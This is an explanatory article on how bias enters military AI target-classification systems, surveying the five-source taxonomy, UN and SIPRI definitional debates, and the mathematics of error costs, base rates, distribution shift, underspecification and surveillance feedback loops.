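# How bias enters military AI systems through data, deployment drift and context transfer

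## What bias means in target classification and the five ways it enters

Target classification is the military task of identifying what a sensor has picked up, such as whether it is a tank or a tractor, a fighter or a farmer, a command post or a school. Armed forces now give part of that task to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine learning, in which software extracts statistical patterns from large sets of examples. Some of these systems advise people and others control weapons. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of future American officers, notes that by the spring of 2026 the United States was using advisory systems to speed up targeting in its war against Iran.

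Bias, in its broadest sense, is a systematic deviation from a standard. A detector is biased if it misjudges trucks whenever they are covered in snow, but not if it misjudges one truck in fifty at random. The standard can be statistical (how often trucks occur on a given road), legal (whom an army may lawfully attack) or moral. This definition is close to the wording of *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Other researchers use the word only for unfair treatment of groups of people, so which failures count as bias depends on the definition.

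### From the sensor to the decision

An army might want software that finds enemy military trucks in drone video. Developers first gather footage from test ranges, exercises and earlier operations, and the detector can learn only from the vehicles, soils, seasons and camera angles in that footage. They then clean it by adjusting the brightness, cropping the frames and throwing out whatever they consider unimportant. Bode and Bhila, who traced bias through the life of military decision software in a 2024 post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, warn that this cleaning can introduce bias of its own, since somebody has to decide what is unimportant.

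Annotators then go through the frames, draw a box around each vehicle and attach a label such as "military truck", "civilian truck" or "bus". The label is the answer the software should learn to give. If an annotator mistakes an olive-green farm lorry for an army vehicle, that error enters the training data. Later steps will rarely expose it, because developers treat the labels as the truth. Records in a target database carry labels too. If an analyst enters a compound as a "military site", other people and programs will reuse that label until somebody checks it.

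In training, an algorithm adjusts the detector's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Developers define closeness with a loss function, a formula that sets the penalty for each kind of mistake. If the penalty is ten points for overlooking a military truck and one point for flagging a civilian one, the trained detector will flag trucks even when the evidence that they are military is weak. According to UNIDIR, developers pass their own values on to the algorithm when they choose these penalties, though they seldom describe the choice that way.

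Testing uses images that the developers held back from training, and a high overall score can hide poor results for one type of vehicle. If the detector correctly classifies 980 of 1,000 test vehicles but misclassifies all 20 civilian water tankers in the set, its accuracy is still 98 per cent. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026), a general study of how to verify AI systems, makes the same point about aggregate scores: the way testers divide the data into subgroups determines which differences they can find. If the held-back images come from the same flights as the training images, they share the same gaps, and the test cannot reveal them.

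Once in service, the detector gives each vehicle a score from 0 to 1. Somebody has to set a threshold that turns this score into a classification. A vehicle that scores 0.62 counts as a target if the threshold is 0.6, but not if it is 0.7. An operator reads the result, or a weapon acts on it, only after the threshold has been applied.

### Who acts on the output

A decision support system is software that informs a human targeting decision without carrying out the attack. It can filter and flag information, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, and recommend actions, including which targets to strike (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*). An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the working draft of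 the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, describes these weapons in nearly the same terms and adds that a weapon still qualifies even when a human operator has set the parameters of the target. Such a weapon does not need AI, and some classifications include landmines.

The truck detector could serve in either a decision support system or an autonomous weapon. In a decision support system, it draws a box on an analyst's screen or adds a truck to a list for a planning cell to review the next day. In an autonomous weapon, a score above the threshold releases the munition. Blanchard and Bruun therefore call the risk of harm direct in the weapon and indirect in the support system, where a person must first accept a false identification and then act on it. An autonomous weapon operates only during a mission, whereas support software can also help draw up target lists beforehand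 and assess the damage afterwards.

The boundary between the two can depend on a setting. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. A classification error therefore passes through a human check only in manual mode.

The value of that human check depends on how people treat a machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on the output more than its accuracy warrants. Blanchard and Bruun worry that it can turn the operator into a passive approver of recommendations. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is premature distrust of output that deserves trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* points to a shortage of behavioural research on automation bias in military settings. This shortage matters because some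 policy relies on the human check. Rosen and Anderson-Samways observe in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy, 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision support systems, although these already shape lethal decisions.

### False positives, false negatives and missed civilians

A false positive is a non-target that the system classifies as a target, such as a civilian lorry marked as a military truck. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give examples involving people. A system trained to treat groups of armed men as targets may misclassify civilians in a region where men carry rifles to hunt or celebrate. A system that looks for temporary command centres may mistake a religious gathering for one if its data did not cover local customs. They expect the danger to be greatest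 where fighters wear no uniform, because a target profile then has to rest on assumptions about how hostile people behave.

A false negative is a target that the system classifies as a non-target. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report on which Bruun and Bo's article draws, mentions a weapon trained only on images of male combatants that therefore overlooks female ones. The report sets such cases aside as an operational problem without humanitarian risk. That is reasonable in a study of law, but the same classification threshold affects both false negatives and false positives. If a force lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 to find more military trucks, it will usually flag more civilian trucks too.

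A missed civilian is a protected person or object that the system fails to detect near a target. The system may identify a truck correctly but miss a person in a wheelchair beside it, so the attack rests on a false account of who is nearby. Bruun and Bo use the wheelchair example for a system whose training images include too few wheelchair users. SIPRI adds that software that estimates civilian presence from phone activity can overlook people with little access to phones or the internet. Phone activity here is a proxy indicator, a measurable sign used in place of something that can't be measured directly.

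Whether a high or low threshold protects civilians depends on what the software is detecting. A high threshold protects them in a detector of military trucks, because doubtful vehicles are excluded, while a low threshold protects them in a detector of civilians, because a doubtful shape then counts as a person. Setting both thresholds high would make the software less likely to flag a target but also less likely to detect a bystander.

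### The five sources

The most widely used list of causes is in Danks and London's *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017), which is mostly about self-driving cars and discusses weapons only briefly. A year later, UNIDIR applied the list to autonomous weapons, with input from Danks. Three of the causes are technical: training data, focus and processing. The other two, context transfer and interpretation, come from the people who use the system.

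Training data bias arises when the examples or labels do not represent the intended use. Danks and London imagine a car meant for the whole United States that learns the driving customs of Pittsburgh because all its data come from there. The car may show no statistical bias relative to Pittsburgh but is biased relative to the country, so whether it is biased depends on its intended use. In a subtler military example from UNIDIR, a weapon's perception could degrade merely because the soil in the war zone differs in composition from the soil where developers collected their data. Weapon developers usually work far from the battlefield, and UNIDIR doubts that representative data are always obtainable, since an enemy may leave no stable context to represent. Developers can correct statistically for a mismatch if they know its size, but they rarely know it.

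More data of the same sort will not always help. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) describes a dataset that accurately records where forces have targeted terrorist cells in a region. If those forces watched some districts far more closely than others, the record reflects where they looked as well as where the cells were. A system trained on it will direct forces back to the same districts. The paper also describes how developers of software meant to recognise legally protected places may treat Western church architecture as typical of all civilian objects. The software may then fail to recognise places of worship built in other styles.

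Focus bias comes from using information that should not count in the decision, however well it predicts. A standard example is a loan model that uses race. The data may show a real correlation between race and default, but many countries forbid lenders to use it. Developers then face what Danks and London call a forced choice between deviating from the legal standard by using race and deviating from the statistical standard by ignoring it. In targeting, the equivalent is using age, gender or race as a proxy for being a combatant, which Blanchard and Bruun single out as a problem in their 2024 paper. Bruun and Bo give a less obvious example, in which a system might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers also rely on them. The cards may well correlate with membership of an armed group, but a migrant worker who has one still becomes a suspect for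 a reason unrelated to fighting.

Deleting a forbidden variable does not eliminate focus bias, because other variables can stand in for it. In UNIDIR's loan example, race is removed from the data but the applicant's address remains, and address often correlates with race. Similarly, a targeting model without a column for ethnicity may still contain district, language or travel pattern. Danks and London give no fixed answer on whether a system may use a sensitive trait that is useful only because it tracks something legitimate that is hard to observe. The same question arises in any war where sensors often cannot detect participation in the fighting, which is what matters legally.

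Processing bias is skew from the learning method itself. Every learning algorithm makes assumptions, and it needs stronger ones when examples are scarce. UNIDIR describes a trade-off between the size and quality of the data, the strength of the assumptions and the accuracy of the result, so an accurate system needs excellent data, correct assumptions, or both. Its military example is the base rate, the share of all observed people or objects that really are targets. A weapon's classifier with too few training samples may have to assume a base rate, and if the assumption is wrong, the weapon can err badly even when the data are accurate and the users well trained. For the truck detector, a built-in assumption that half the vehicles on a road are military would raise the score of every farm lorry on it.

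The training method can also produce what Bode and Bhila call class-imbalance bias. A neural network, the layered kind of model behind most image recognition, tends to recognise a category less reliably if that category is rare in the training set. If ambulances make up one vehicle in a hundred, a detector that never outputs "ambulance" is wrong about only one per cent of the vehicles, so a loss function that counts all mistakes equally does little to correct it. Developers have to take deliberate steps to counter this, such as adding synthetic images of the rare category.

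Context transfer means using a system in a place, for a task or on a population it was not designed for. UNIDIR's example is an autonomous weapon that works well on open terrain and is then used in a densely populated city. The weapon is the same, but the patterns that separated targets from background in the open may no longer do so among parked cars, market stalls and crowds. UNIDIR holds commanders responsible for knowing a weapon's intended contexts and keeping to them, but it also notes that armed forces have a well-documented habit of using weapons in settings and against targets they were not designed for. The temptation to do this grows when command and control weakens.

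Bad training data and context transfer can both produce a detector that fails in a city. UNIDIR distinguishes them by whether the system also fails in the context it was meant for. Inappropriate training data cause errors even in that context, while transfer causes them only outside it. For the truck detector, the specification defines the intended context. If it covers performance "in all terrain in the region" and the developers trained the detector on desert footage, the failure in the city is training data bias, and the developers are responsible. If it is limited to "open desert" and a commander sends the detector over a city anyway, the failure is due to context transfer, and the commander is responsible.

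Danks and London concede that the line between transfer bias and training data bias is fine. They class it as transfer bias when a car intended for the United States fails in Britain, where people drive on the left. If its makers had intended it for worldwide use, the same failure would be a training data problem. They also note that intended contexts are often not stated explicitly. When the intended use is unwritten or vague, the test can't be used to tell which bias it is, and each side can blame the other. Blanchard and Bruun's 2024 paper blurs the line further by including, under transfer-context bias, cases in which developers failed to account for all the intended uses. Under UNIDIR's test, those cases are training data bias.

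Interpretation bias is error that arises when a user misunderstands what a system's output measures. UNIDIR imagines a weapon that identifies and fires on ships that cross a certain boundary. It classifies ships as "inside" or "outside", but the commander wrongly believes that it classifies them as "adversary" or "friendly". When the weapon fires on friendly ships that cross the line and ignores hostile ships waiting just beyond it, the commander concludes that it is badly skewed, although it is working as designed. UNIDIR concedes that "user failure" might be a more accurate name for this bias.

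A mistake of this kind can also occur between two pieces of software. In a monitoring system that Danks and London describe, one component assigns each person a "surveillance value" and another uses it to decide whom to follow. The value might represent uncertainty about who the person is, the probability that the person is acting suspiciously now, or resemblance to past offenders. UNIDIR warns that a component could treat uncertainty about someone's identity as the probability that the person is a terrorist. People about whom the system has little information would then rank highest for surveillance.

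Interpretation bias differs from automation bias. A commander can understand that 0.62 is a resemblance score and still trust it too much, or be duly sceptical of the machine and still misunderstand the number. Training on how the output is defined would help with the misunderstanding but might not reduce the excessive trust.

The five sources often act together. UNIDIR's civilian example is software that American courts and parole boards used to predict reoffending. It had a training data problem because its data reflected heavier policing of some groups. It also had an interpretation problem because users read the score as the likelihood of another crime when it predicted another arrest. This misreading kept them from correcting for what they knew about policing. Danks and London say that their categories overlap and may not be complete. The list has no separate category for a system that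 was right when it entered service and went wrong because the world changed, which matters a good deal in war.

### Older and newer ways of sorting the causes

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias into three categories. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and attitudes. Technical bias comes from the constraints of the technology. Emergent bias appears in use. Bode and Bhila apply these categories to military decision support at four stages: data assembly, design and development, use, and review after use. SIPRI's reports also sort bias by origin: in society, in data processing and algorithm development, or in use.

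Drift, in the table's sixth row, is a change that builds up over time in the data a system encounters within its intended context.

| What goes wrong | Danks and London; UNIDIR | Bode and Bhila, after Friedman and Nissenbaum | SIPRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data or labels do not represent the intended use | Training data | Pre-existing, if the cause is social; otherwise technical | Society; also data processing, for labels |
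| Information that should not count | Focus | Pre-existing or technical | Data processing and algorithm development |
| Assumptions or objectives of the learning method | Processing | Technical | Data processing and algorithm development |
| Use outside the intended context | Context transfer | Emergent | Use |
| User misreads the output | Interpretation | Emergent | Use |
| The world changes after deployment (drift) | No category of its own | Emergent | Use |
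| User trusts the output too much (automation bias) | No category of its own | Emergent | Use |

The 2017 list is better at separating technical faults, while the other two schemes make a fault's social origin easier to see. Neither of those two has an obvious category for UNIDIR's soil example. SIPRI puts under-represented environments under "society" along with under-represented people, which stretches the word, since inequality between groups doesn't explain why a test range has different soil. The 2017 list puts a racist label and an unfamiliar soil type under one heading. A developer might fix both by collecting better data, but anyone asking why the racist label was there needs the category of pre-existing bias.

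The newer sources agree on drift. Encode Justice (2024), an advocacy group that applied the 1996 scheme to autonomous weapons, lists model drift and degradation under emergent bias. SIPRI puts drift under use and gives a reason to expect it in war, which is that fighting changes the population a system has to recognise. The number of people with disabilities rises as a conflict goes on, and civilians change how and where they move. The truck detector would face the same problem if the enemy ran short of army trucks and began to requisition farm lorries. It could then fail even though the place and task were right, the commander had stayed within the specification, and the original data were good. Under UNIDIR's test, this failure looks like training data bias because it occurs inside the intended context, but more careful data collection at the start would not have prevented it. The remedy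 is monitoring and retraining, which is a reason to treat drift separately from both bad data and transfer.

Feedback can carry bias from one category into another. Bode and Bhila describe a support system that repeatedly marks people of a certain gender and appearance, from a certain neighbourhood, as suspected threats. If nobody corrects it and it keeps learning from its own results, this pattern in use becomes training data, and the system can come to treat everyone who fits that description as a threat. They also cite research suggesting that people can pick up a system's bias and keep repeating it after they stop working with the system.

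### The dispute over the word

UNIDIR, like Danks and London, uses "bias" to mean any deviation from a standard, whether harmful, harmless or useful. SIPRI's 2025 report uses the term more narrowly, for a military AI system that is "unintentionally inclined towards or against" certain individuals or groups in a way that is systemic and unfair. "Systemic" here means that the harm stems from structural inequality, which excludes incidental error.

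The two definitions give different results in some cases. A weapon programmed to attack one type of enemy tank is biased towards that tank in the neutral sense, which nobody objects to, but it is not biased under SIPRI's definition. Software that overlooks people in wheelchairs because its images lacked them is biased in both senses. A detector that confuses rocks with vehicles on unfamiliar soil, and so endangers everyone in the area equally, is biased only in the neutral sense. A review that looked only for unfairness between groups could pass this detector, even though its mistakes can kill people.

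SIPRI's definition, read strictly, excludes deliberate discrimination. If an army chose to treat all young men in a district as hostile and built software to match, the result would be unfair to a group, but it would not be unintended. SIPRI is inconsistent on this point, since its summary includes "unintentionally" while an earlier definition in the body of the report omits it. Bruun and Bo write "often unintentionally", which allows for deliberate discrimination.

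Blanchard and Bruun's 2024 paper attributes the disagreement to motive. People who want reliable systems favour the neutral account, while people who worry about discrimination, drawing on experience from healthcare and policing, favour the other. The paper found that states had no agreed definition and had argued over whether bias is wanted or unwanted, intended or unintended. The states that raised the subject did share a concern about race, gender and class, and SIPRI built its definition on that concern. The definition is a well-founded account of what worries diplomats, but it is less suited to an engineer or a weapons reviewer, who also has to find the soil problem.

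The wording matters in negotiations. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS asks states to prevent and mitigate, as far as possible, "unintended bias, including bias in data sets", and covers automation bias in a separate clause. Bode and Bhila had already objected to "unintended bias" when it appeared in the group's 2023 report. They accept that there may be a technical reason for the phrase, since every AI system works by giving some features more weight than others. But they argue that it plays down how bias affects particular groups of people, and that bias can be unlawful whether or not anyone intended it. The clause is also in a list of measures that states "should" take in addition to their legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, asked the group in its March 2026 statement *Box IV* to delete the phrase about additional obligations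 and negotiate the text into a binding instrument. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript.

The best argument for using "bias" in a neutral sense is that some bias is deliberate. UNIDIR remarks that arguably the only way to remove all of it would be to use a random number generator with no preferences or constraints, which no one wants in a weapon. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to favour one category of target over another. Danks and London give the example of a weapon with an "ethical governor", a module that stops it from firing at perceived enemy combatants near a UNESCO-protected historical site. The module makes the weapon's decisions worse by a purely statistical standard but better by a moral one. Developers also accept a small, steady skew in exchange for a model that varies less from one sample of data to the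 next (the bias-variance trade-off), and they sometimes add a skew to cancel a known one. Cancelling works only if they know the size and direction of the original skew, which they often won't in a war zone.

The neutral sense also has a drawback, which is that calling a system "biased" conveys almost nothing. Danks and London accept this and conclude that anyone who alleges bias must say which standard the system deviates from, and by how much. Maghool and Ceravolo similarly hold that bias in AI has meaning only relative to a defined goal or reference. Naming the standard also helps people who care mainly about fairness, because unequal outcomes alone don't prove that a system is unfair. UNIDIR gives the example of a warehouse that hires people by their ability to lift 40 kilograms and ends up with more men. If the job requires that lifting, the rule uses only relevant information. Likewise,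 software that flags more men than women among people firing at a patrol may reflect who is firing. If it also flags men standing at a bus stop, it deviates from a legal standard, since it marks civilians as targets, and from a moral one, since it does so because they are men.

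## The mathematics of errors from learning, drift and context transfer

A learning algorithm chooses, from all the detectors it could produce, one whose average penalty on the training examples is low. Let x be the input (for the truck detector, an image of a vehicle), y the correct label, h(x) the detector's answer and ℓ the loss function. Training then tries to minimise the expected risk:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)]

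E means the average over the training distribution, which is the mix of vehicles, weather, roads and camera angles that the examples came from.

A detector's overall error rate is the average of its error rates on each group of vehicles, weighted by each group's share of the data. If the detector misclassifies half of a group that makes up 1 per cent of the data, correcting all those errors would lower the overall error rate by only 0.5 points. Cutting the error rate on the other 99 per cent of vehicles from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would lower it by 0.99 points, so if the algorithm can make only one of these improvements, minimising overall error favours the majority. A test on held-out images weights the groups in the same way, so a low overall error rate can hide a high one for the minority. According to D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for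 Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, such a test supports a guarantee about aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. It does not guarantee performance on any one group or on data from elsewhere.

### How the costs of errors set the threshold

Suppose the detector gives a probability p that a vehicle is a target. Flagging a civilian vehicle has a cost C_FP, overlooking a military one has a cost C_FN, and correct answers cost nothing. Flagging the vehicle is a mistake only if it is civilian, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of leaving it alone is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

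p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this rule in a more general form. Equal penalties for the two kinds of error give a threshold of 50 per cent, which standard algorithms use implicitly. The truck detector's penalty for overlooking a military truck is ten times its penalty for flagging a civilian one, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9 per cent. It therefore flags even vehicles that are almost ten times as likely to be civilian as military. Reversing the penalties raises the threshold to 91 per cent.

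Elkan points out that acting as if one class is true can be optimal even when another is more probable, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The same reasoning in a weapon would direct fire at vehicles that are most likely civilian. The formula is correct given the costs, but it doesn't establish that the costs are right or that the law allows anyone to trade one of these errors for the other.

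The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two misclassification costs, which can vary from case to case. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) therefore gives each record its own threshold. With this method, a force could require more certainty about a truck beside a market than about one on an empty road.

The rule also depends on calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Among vehicles that score 0.9, nine in ten should be targets. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical software, shows that a user with one fixed threshold needs only that cases scoring above the threshold have a probability above it and cases scoring below it have a lower one. The paper also warns that calibration alone is worth little, since a forecast that gives every case the base rate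 as its score is perfectly calibrated but useless. If scores are overconfident, a threshold computed from costs no longer produces the intended error rates. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) raises this problem and adds that the plain rule has no option to abstain when the evidence is poor.

### Base rates and precision

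Commanders usually want to know how many of the flagged vehicles are really targets. This share is the precision, and it depends on the base rate as well as on the detector:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The table applies the formula to an invented detector that finds 90 per cent of targets, on roads that carry 100,000 vehicles.

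| Base rate | False-positive rate | Targets flagged | Non-targets flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9,000 of 10,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 90 of 100 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 90 of 100 | 2,997 | 3% |

The detector is identical in the first two rows. It finds the same share of targets and wrongly flags the same share of civilian vehicles, but on the second road more than nine in ten of the vehicles it flags are civilian. An operator who learned to trust its flags when 91 per cent were correct could not tell from the scores that this had changed. Overall accuracy would not reveal the change either, because it is still 99 per cent. A detector that never flagged anything would be more accurate on the second road, at 99.9 per cent. Flores and colleagues note that comparing accuracy between samples with different base rates is generally not meaningful, and the second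 row is an extreme example.

In the third row, the district also has a local type of pickup that resembles an army vehicle. If this pickup makes up a tenth of civilian traffic and the detector flags 21 per cent of them, against 1 per cent of other civilian vehicles, the overall false-positive rate is 3 per cent. Most of the fall in precision, from 91 to 8 per cent, comes from the scarcity of targets and would happen even if the detector flagged these pickups no more often than other civilian vehicles. The pickup accounts for the rest. It also concentrates the errors, so that about 70 per cent of the false positives fall on a tenth of the civilian vehicles. Judged by precision alone, the base rate is the larger problem, but the owners of those pickups would have good reason to consider the higher error rate on their vehicles more serious.

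### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. Write p(x, y) for how often each combination of image and label occurs. It can be split in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) × p(x) = p(x|y) × p(y)

The bar means "given", so p(y|x) is the probability of a label given an image. Each kind of shift changes one factor but not the one it is multiplied by.

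In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. When a detector trained on desert footage is used in a forest, for example, the images are different but any given image still has the same correct answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, and lists blurred cameras and unexpected fog among the other causes. A perfect detector would be unaffected, but a real one fits closely only where it had plenty of examples, so it has to extrapolate in the forest.

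In a label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. For example, if most of the fighters leave a district, they make up a smaller share of the people under observation, but fighters and civilians each look the same as before. An ambiguous figure is now much less likely to be a fighter, so the old scores are too high. The drop from the first row of the table to the second is a label shift.

In a concept shift, p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same. Suppose an army turns a barracks into a clinic without altering the walls, roof or car park. The overhead image is the same as last year's, but the correct label has changed. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which deals with educational software, describes this as perhaps the hardest of the three types of shift to adapt to, because p(y|x) is what a classifier estimates. Training on more images won't help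 with the clinic, so the information has to come from another source, such as a maintained database or somebody on the ground.

Correcting for a shift requires deciding which kind it is, because covariate shift assumes that p(y|x) stays constant, while label shift assumes that p(x|y) does. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate this with a pneumonia predictor whose only input is whether the patient coughs. In an epidemic, a cough becomes a much stronger sign of pneumonia, so a clinic that assumed p(y|x) was constant would underestimate the danger. They recommend the label-shift assumption where the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms and objects cause images. The assumption suits "military site" less well than "truck", because whether a building is a military site depends on what people do inside it,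 and often none of that is visible.

Actual deployments tend to mix the types. In the pickup example, targets became rarer and civilian traffic also looked different, so neither pure assumption holds. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that the pure assumptions are insufficient for common tasks, and analyses shifts in which a label shift and a covariate shift occur in sequence. Drift and context transfer can each involve any of the three types. A system trained on desert data and sent over a city may encounter new images, a lower base rate and buildings with different uses all at once.

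A change in the mix of people can raise the error rate even if nobody's risk changes. Suppose a system that classifies people has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent for group A and 10 per cent for group B, perhaps because people in group B often carry long tools. At first, group B makes up 5 per cent of the civilians in view, and the overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%. Then displaced families arrive and group B's share rises to 50 per cent. The overall rate becomes 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%, almost four times as high, with no change in the model. Group B's share of all false positives rises from about a third to 91 per cent.

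A monitoring team that tracked only the overall rate would date the problem to the arrival of the displaced families. Drift caused the jump in that rate, but the risk for a member of group B was 10 per cent all along. The original average hid the gap between the groups.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Shift is harder to plan for because training can produce different detectors with the same test score. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. In their simplest example, an epidemic forecast, many combinations of transmission rate and infectious period produce the same early growth in cases and so fit the data identically. The resulting forecasts of peak infections can differ by orders of magnitude, and which one the forecaster gets depends on an arbitrary starting value in the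 fitting procedure.

In an image recognition experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of a standard neural network, varying only the random seed, a number that fixes the starting values and other chance elements of training. On the ordinary test the copies scored 75.9 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score did not reliably predict its score on corrupted images.

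The copies also differed in which images they got wrong. For one set of object classes, pairs of copies disagreed on about 25 per cent of ordinary test images and on 51 per cent of photographs of such objects in unusual settings. In a medical case, ten copies of a model that detects eye disease were tested on images from a type of camera missing from their training data. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one, where a threshold of 0.6 would mean different things for each copy.

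D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which a model learns the wrong clue because using it improves the training score. Their example is a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Every well-trained copy of that model would learn to use the ink. With underspecification, two clues improve the score equally. If every army truck in the footage has both a certain chassis and a green tarpaulin, a detector can score well by using either. The random seed may determine which one it uses, and the difference appears only when the enemy changes its tarpaulins.

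The differences between copies can be small. On the photographs in unusual settings, the copies averaged only 26 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the loss they shared was far larger than the differences between them. The evidence that copies differ in how they treat groups of people is weaker still. Ten copies of a skin-condition model varied in how well they performed on different skin types, but the variation was hard to attribute to chance for only one skin type, and D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory. Even so, a detector that its developers retrain and release with an unchanged test score may behave differently in the field, so a field test of the old version does not cover the new one.

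### Correcting for a shift

If only the base rate has changed, there is an exact way to repair the scores. Elkan proved the formula, and it is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of "target" divided by the probability of "non-target":

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

If a detector trained at a base rate of 10 per cent gives a vehicle a score of 0.90, the uncorrected odds that the vehicle is a target are 9 to 1. The base-rate odds were 1 to 9 in training and are 1 to 999 on the new road, so the correction factor is 9/999, or about 0.009. Multiplying the uncorrected odds by this factor gives new odds of 0.081, or a corrected probability of 7.5 per cent. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, describes an equivalent method, which is to leave the scores alone and move the threshold. A vehicle would need an uncorrected score of 0.991 to have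 an even chance of being a target on the new road.

The correction is valid only if targets and non-targets each look as they did before (the label-shift assumption), the original scores are calibrated, and the new base rate is known. In a war, measuring that rate is often the purpose of the surveillance.

Lipton and colleagues showed how to estimate it without any new labels. For two classes their method comes down to simple algebra, because the share of vehicles that the detector flags combines correct detections and false positives in a known way:

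new base rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

On the second road in the table, the detector flags 1.089 per cent of vehicles. With a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the formula gives the correct share of targets, 0.1 per cent. Besides the label-shift assumption, the method needs training examples of every class that occurs in the new place and a detector that flags targets and non-targets at different rates.

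The correction fails badly on the road with the pickups. There the detector flags 3.087 per cent of vehicles, and the analyst, who still believes that the false-positive rate is 1 per cent, calculates a base rate of 2.3 per cent when the true figure is 0.1 per cent. The analyst would conclude that enemy vehicles are 23 times as common as they are, and that 68 per cent of the flagged vehicles are targets when only 3 per cent are. The correction makes unfamiliar civilian traffic look like an enemy build-up. Even if the true false-positive rate were only 1.2 per cent instead of 1, the estimated base rate would be more than three times its real value. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) mentions that the calculation can amplify slight errors in the measured error rates.

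Importance weighting corrects the training instead of the scores. Developers multiply the penalty on each training example by the ratio of that kind of example's frequency in use to its frequency in the training set. If p is the training distribution and q is the distribution in use, the weight is q(x)/p(x) under covariate shift and q(y)/p(y) under label shift. If snowy images make up 2 per cent of the training set and 40 per cent of the images in use, each snowy image gets a weight of 20 and every other image gets about 0.6.

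The method needs unlabelled data from the new place to estimate the weights, a correct assumption about which factor is constant, and at least some training examples of everything the detector will meet. If the training set has no snowy images, p(x) is zero for them and the weight is undefined. With 200 snowy images in a set of 10,000, those 200 carry 40 per cent of the total weight, and one wrong label among them does as much damage as about 33 wrong labels among the other images. Neither correction helps with the clinic in the old barracks. UNIDIR's caution that developers rarely know the full extent of a mismatch applies to both corrections. Experiments on safeguards are needed to show whether they help in practice.

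### Feedback from the system's own surveillance

All these calculations assume that new data arrive independently of the system. That assumption fails if the system determines where data are collected. For example, it might send drones to the district with the most recorded enemy activity. The drones can record activity only where they fly, so that district gains new records. Retraining the system on those records as labels makes it more likely to send the next day's drones to the same district.

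*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop for police patrols with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. The urn's red and black balls represent past crime records in two areas. Each day the police draw a ball to choose an area to patrol, then put it back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

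If the two areas have the same crime rate, the urn's long-run share of red balls is random rather than an even split, and its distribution depends only on the number of balls of each colour at the start. If the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, the share of patrols going to the second area converges to 100 per cent with probability 1. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with drug crime data from two areas of Oakland, California. A fair division would have sent 56.7 per cent of patrols to the area with more crime, but the simulation converged on 100 per cent. Adding crimes that residents reported, which don't depend on where patrols go, reduced the distortion but didn't remove it.

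Their remedy is to discount records from heavily patrolled areas. If 90 per cent of patrols go to one of two areas, the police discard 90 per cent of the incidents they discover there and 10 per cent of those in the other. With equal crime rates, both areas then contribute records at the same rate, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In simulations, the corrected urn converged on the true proportions.

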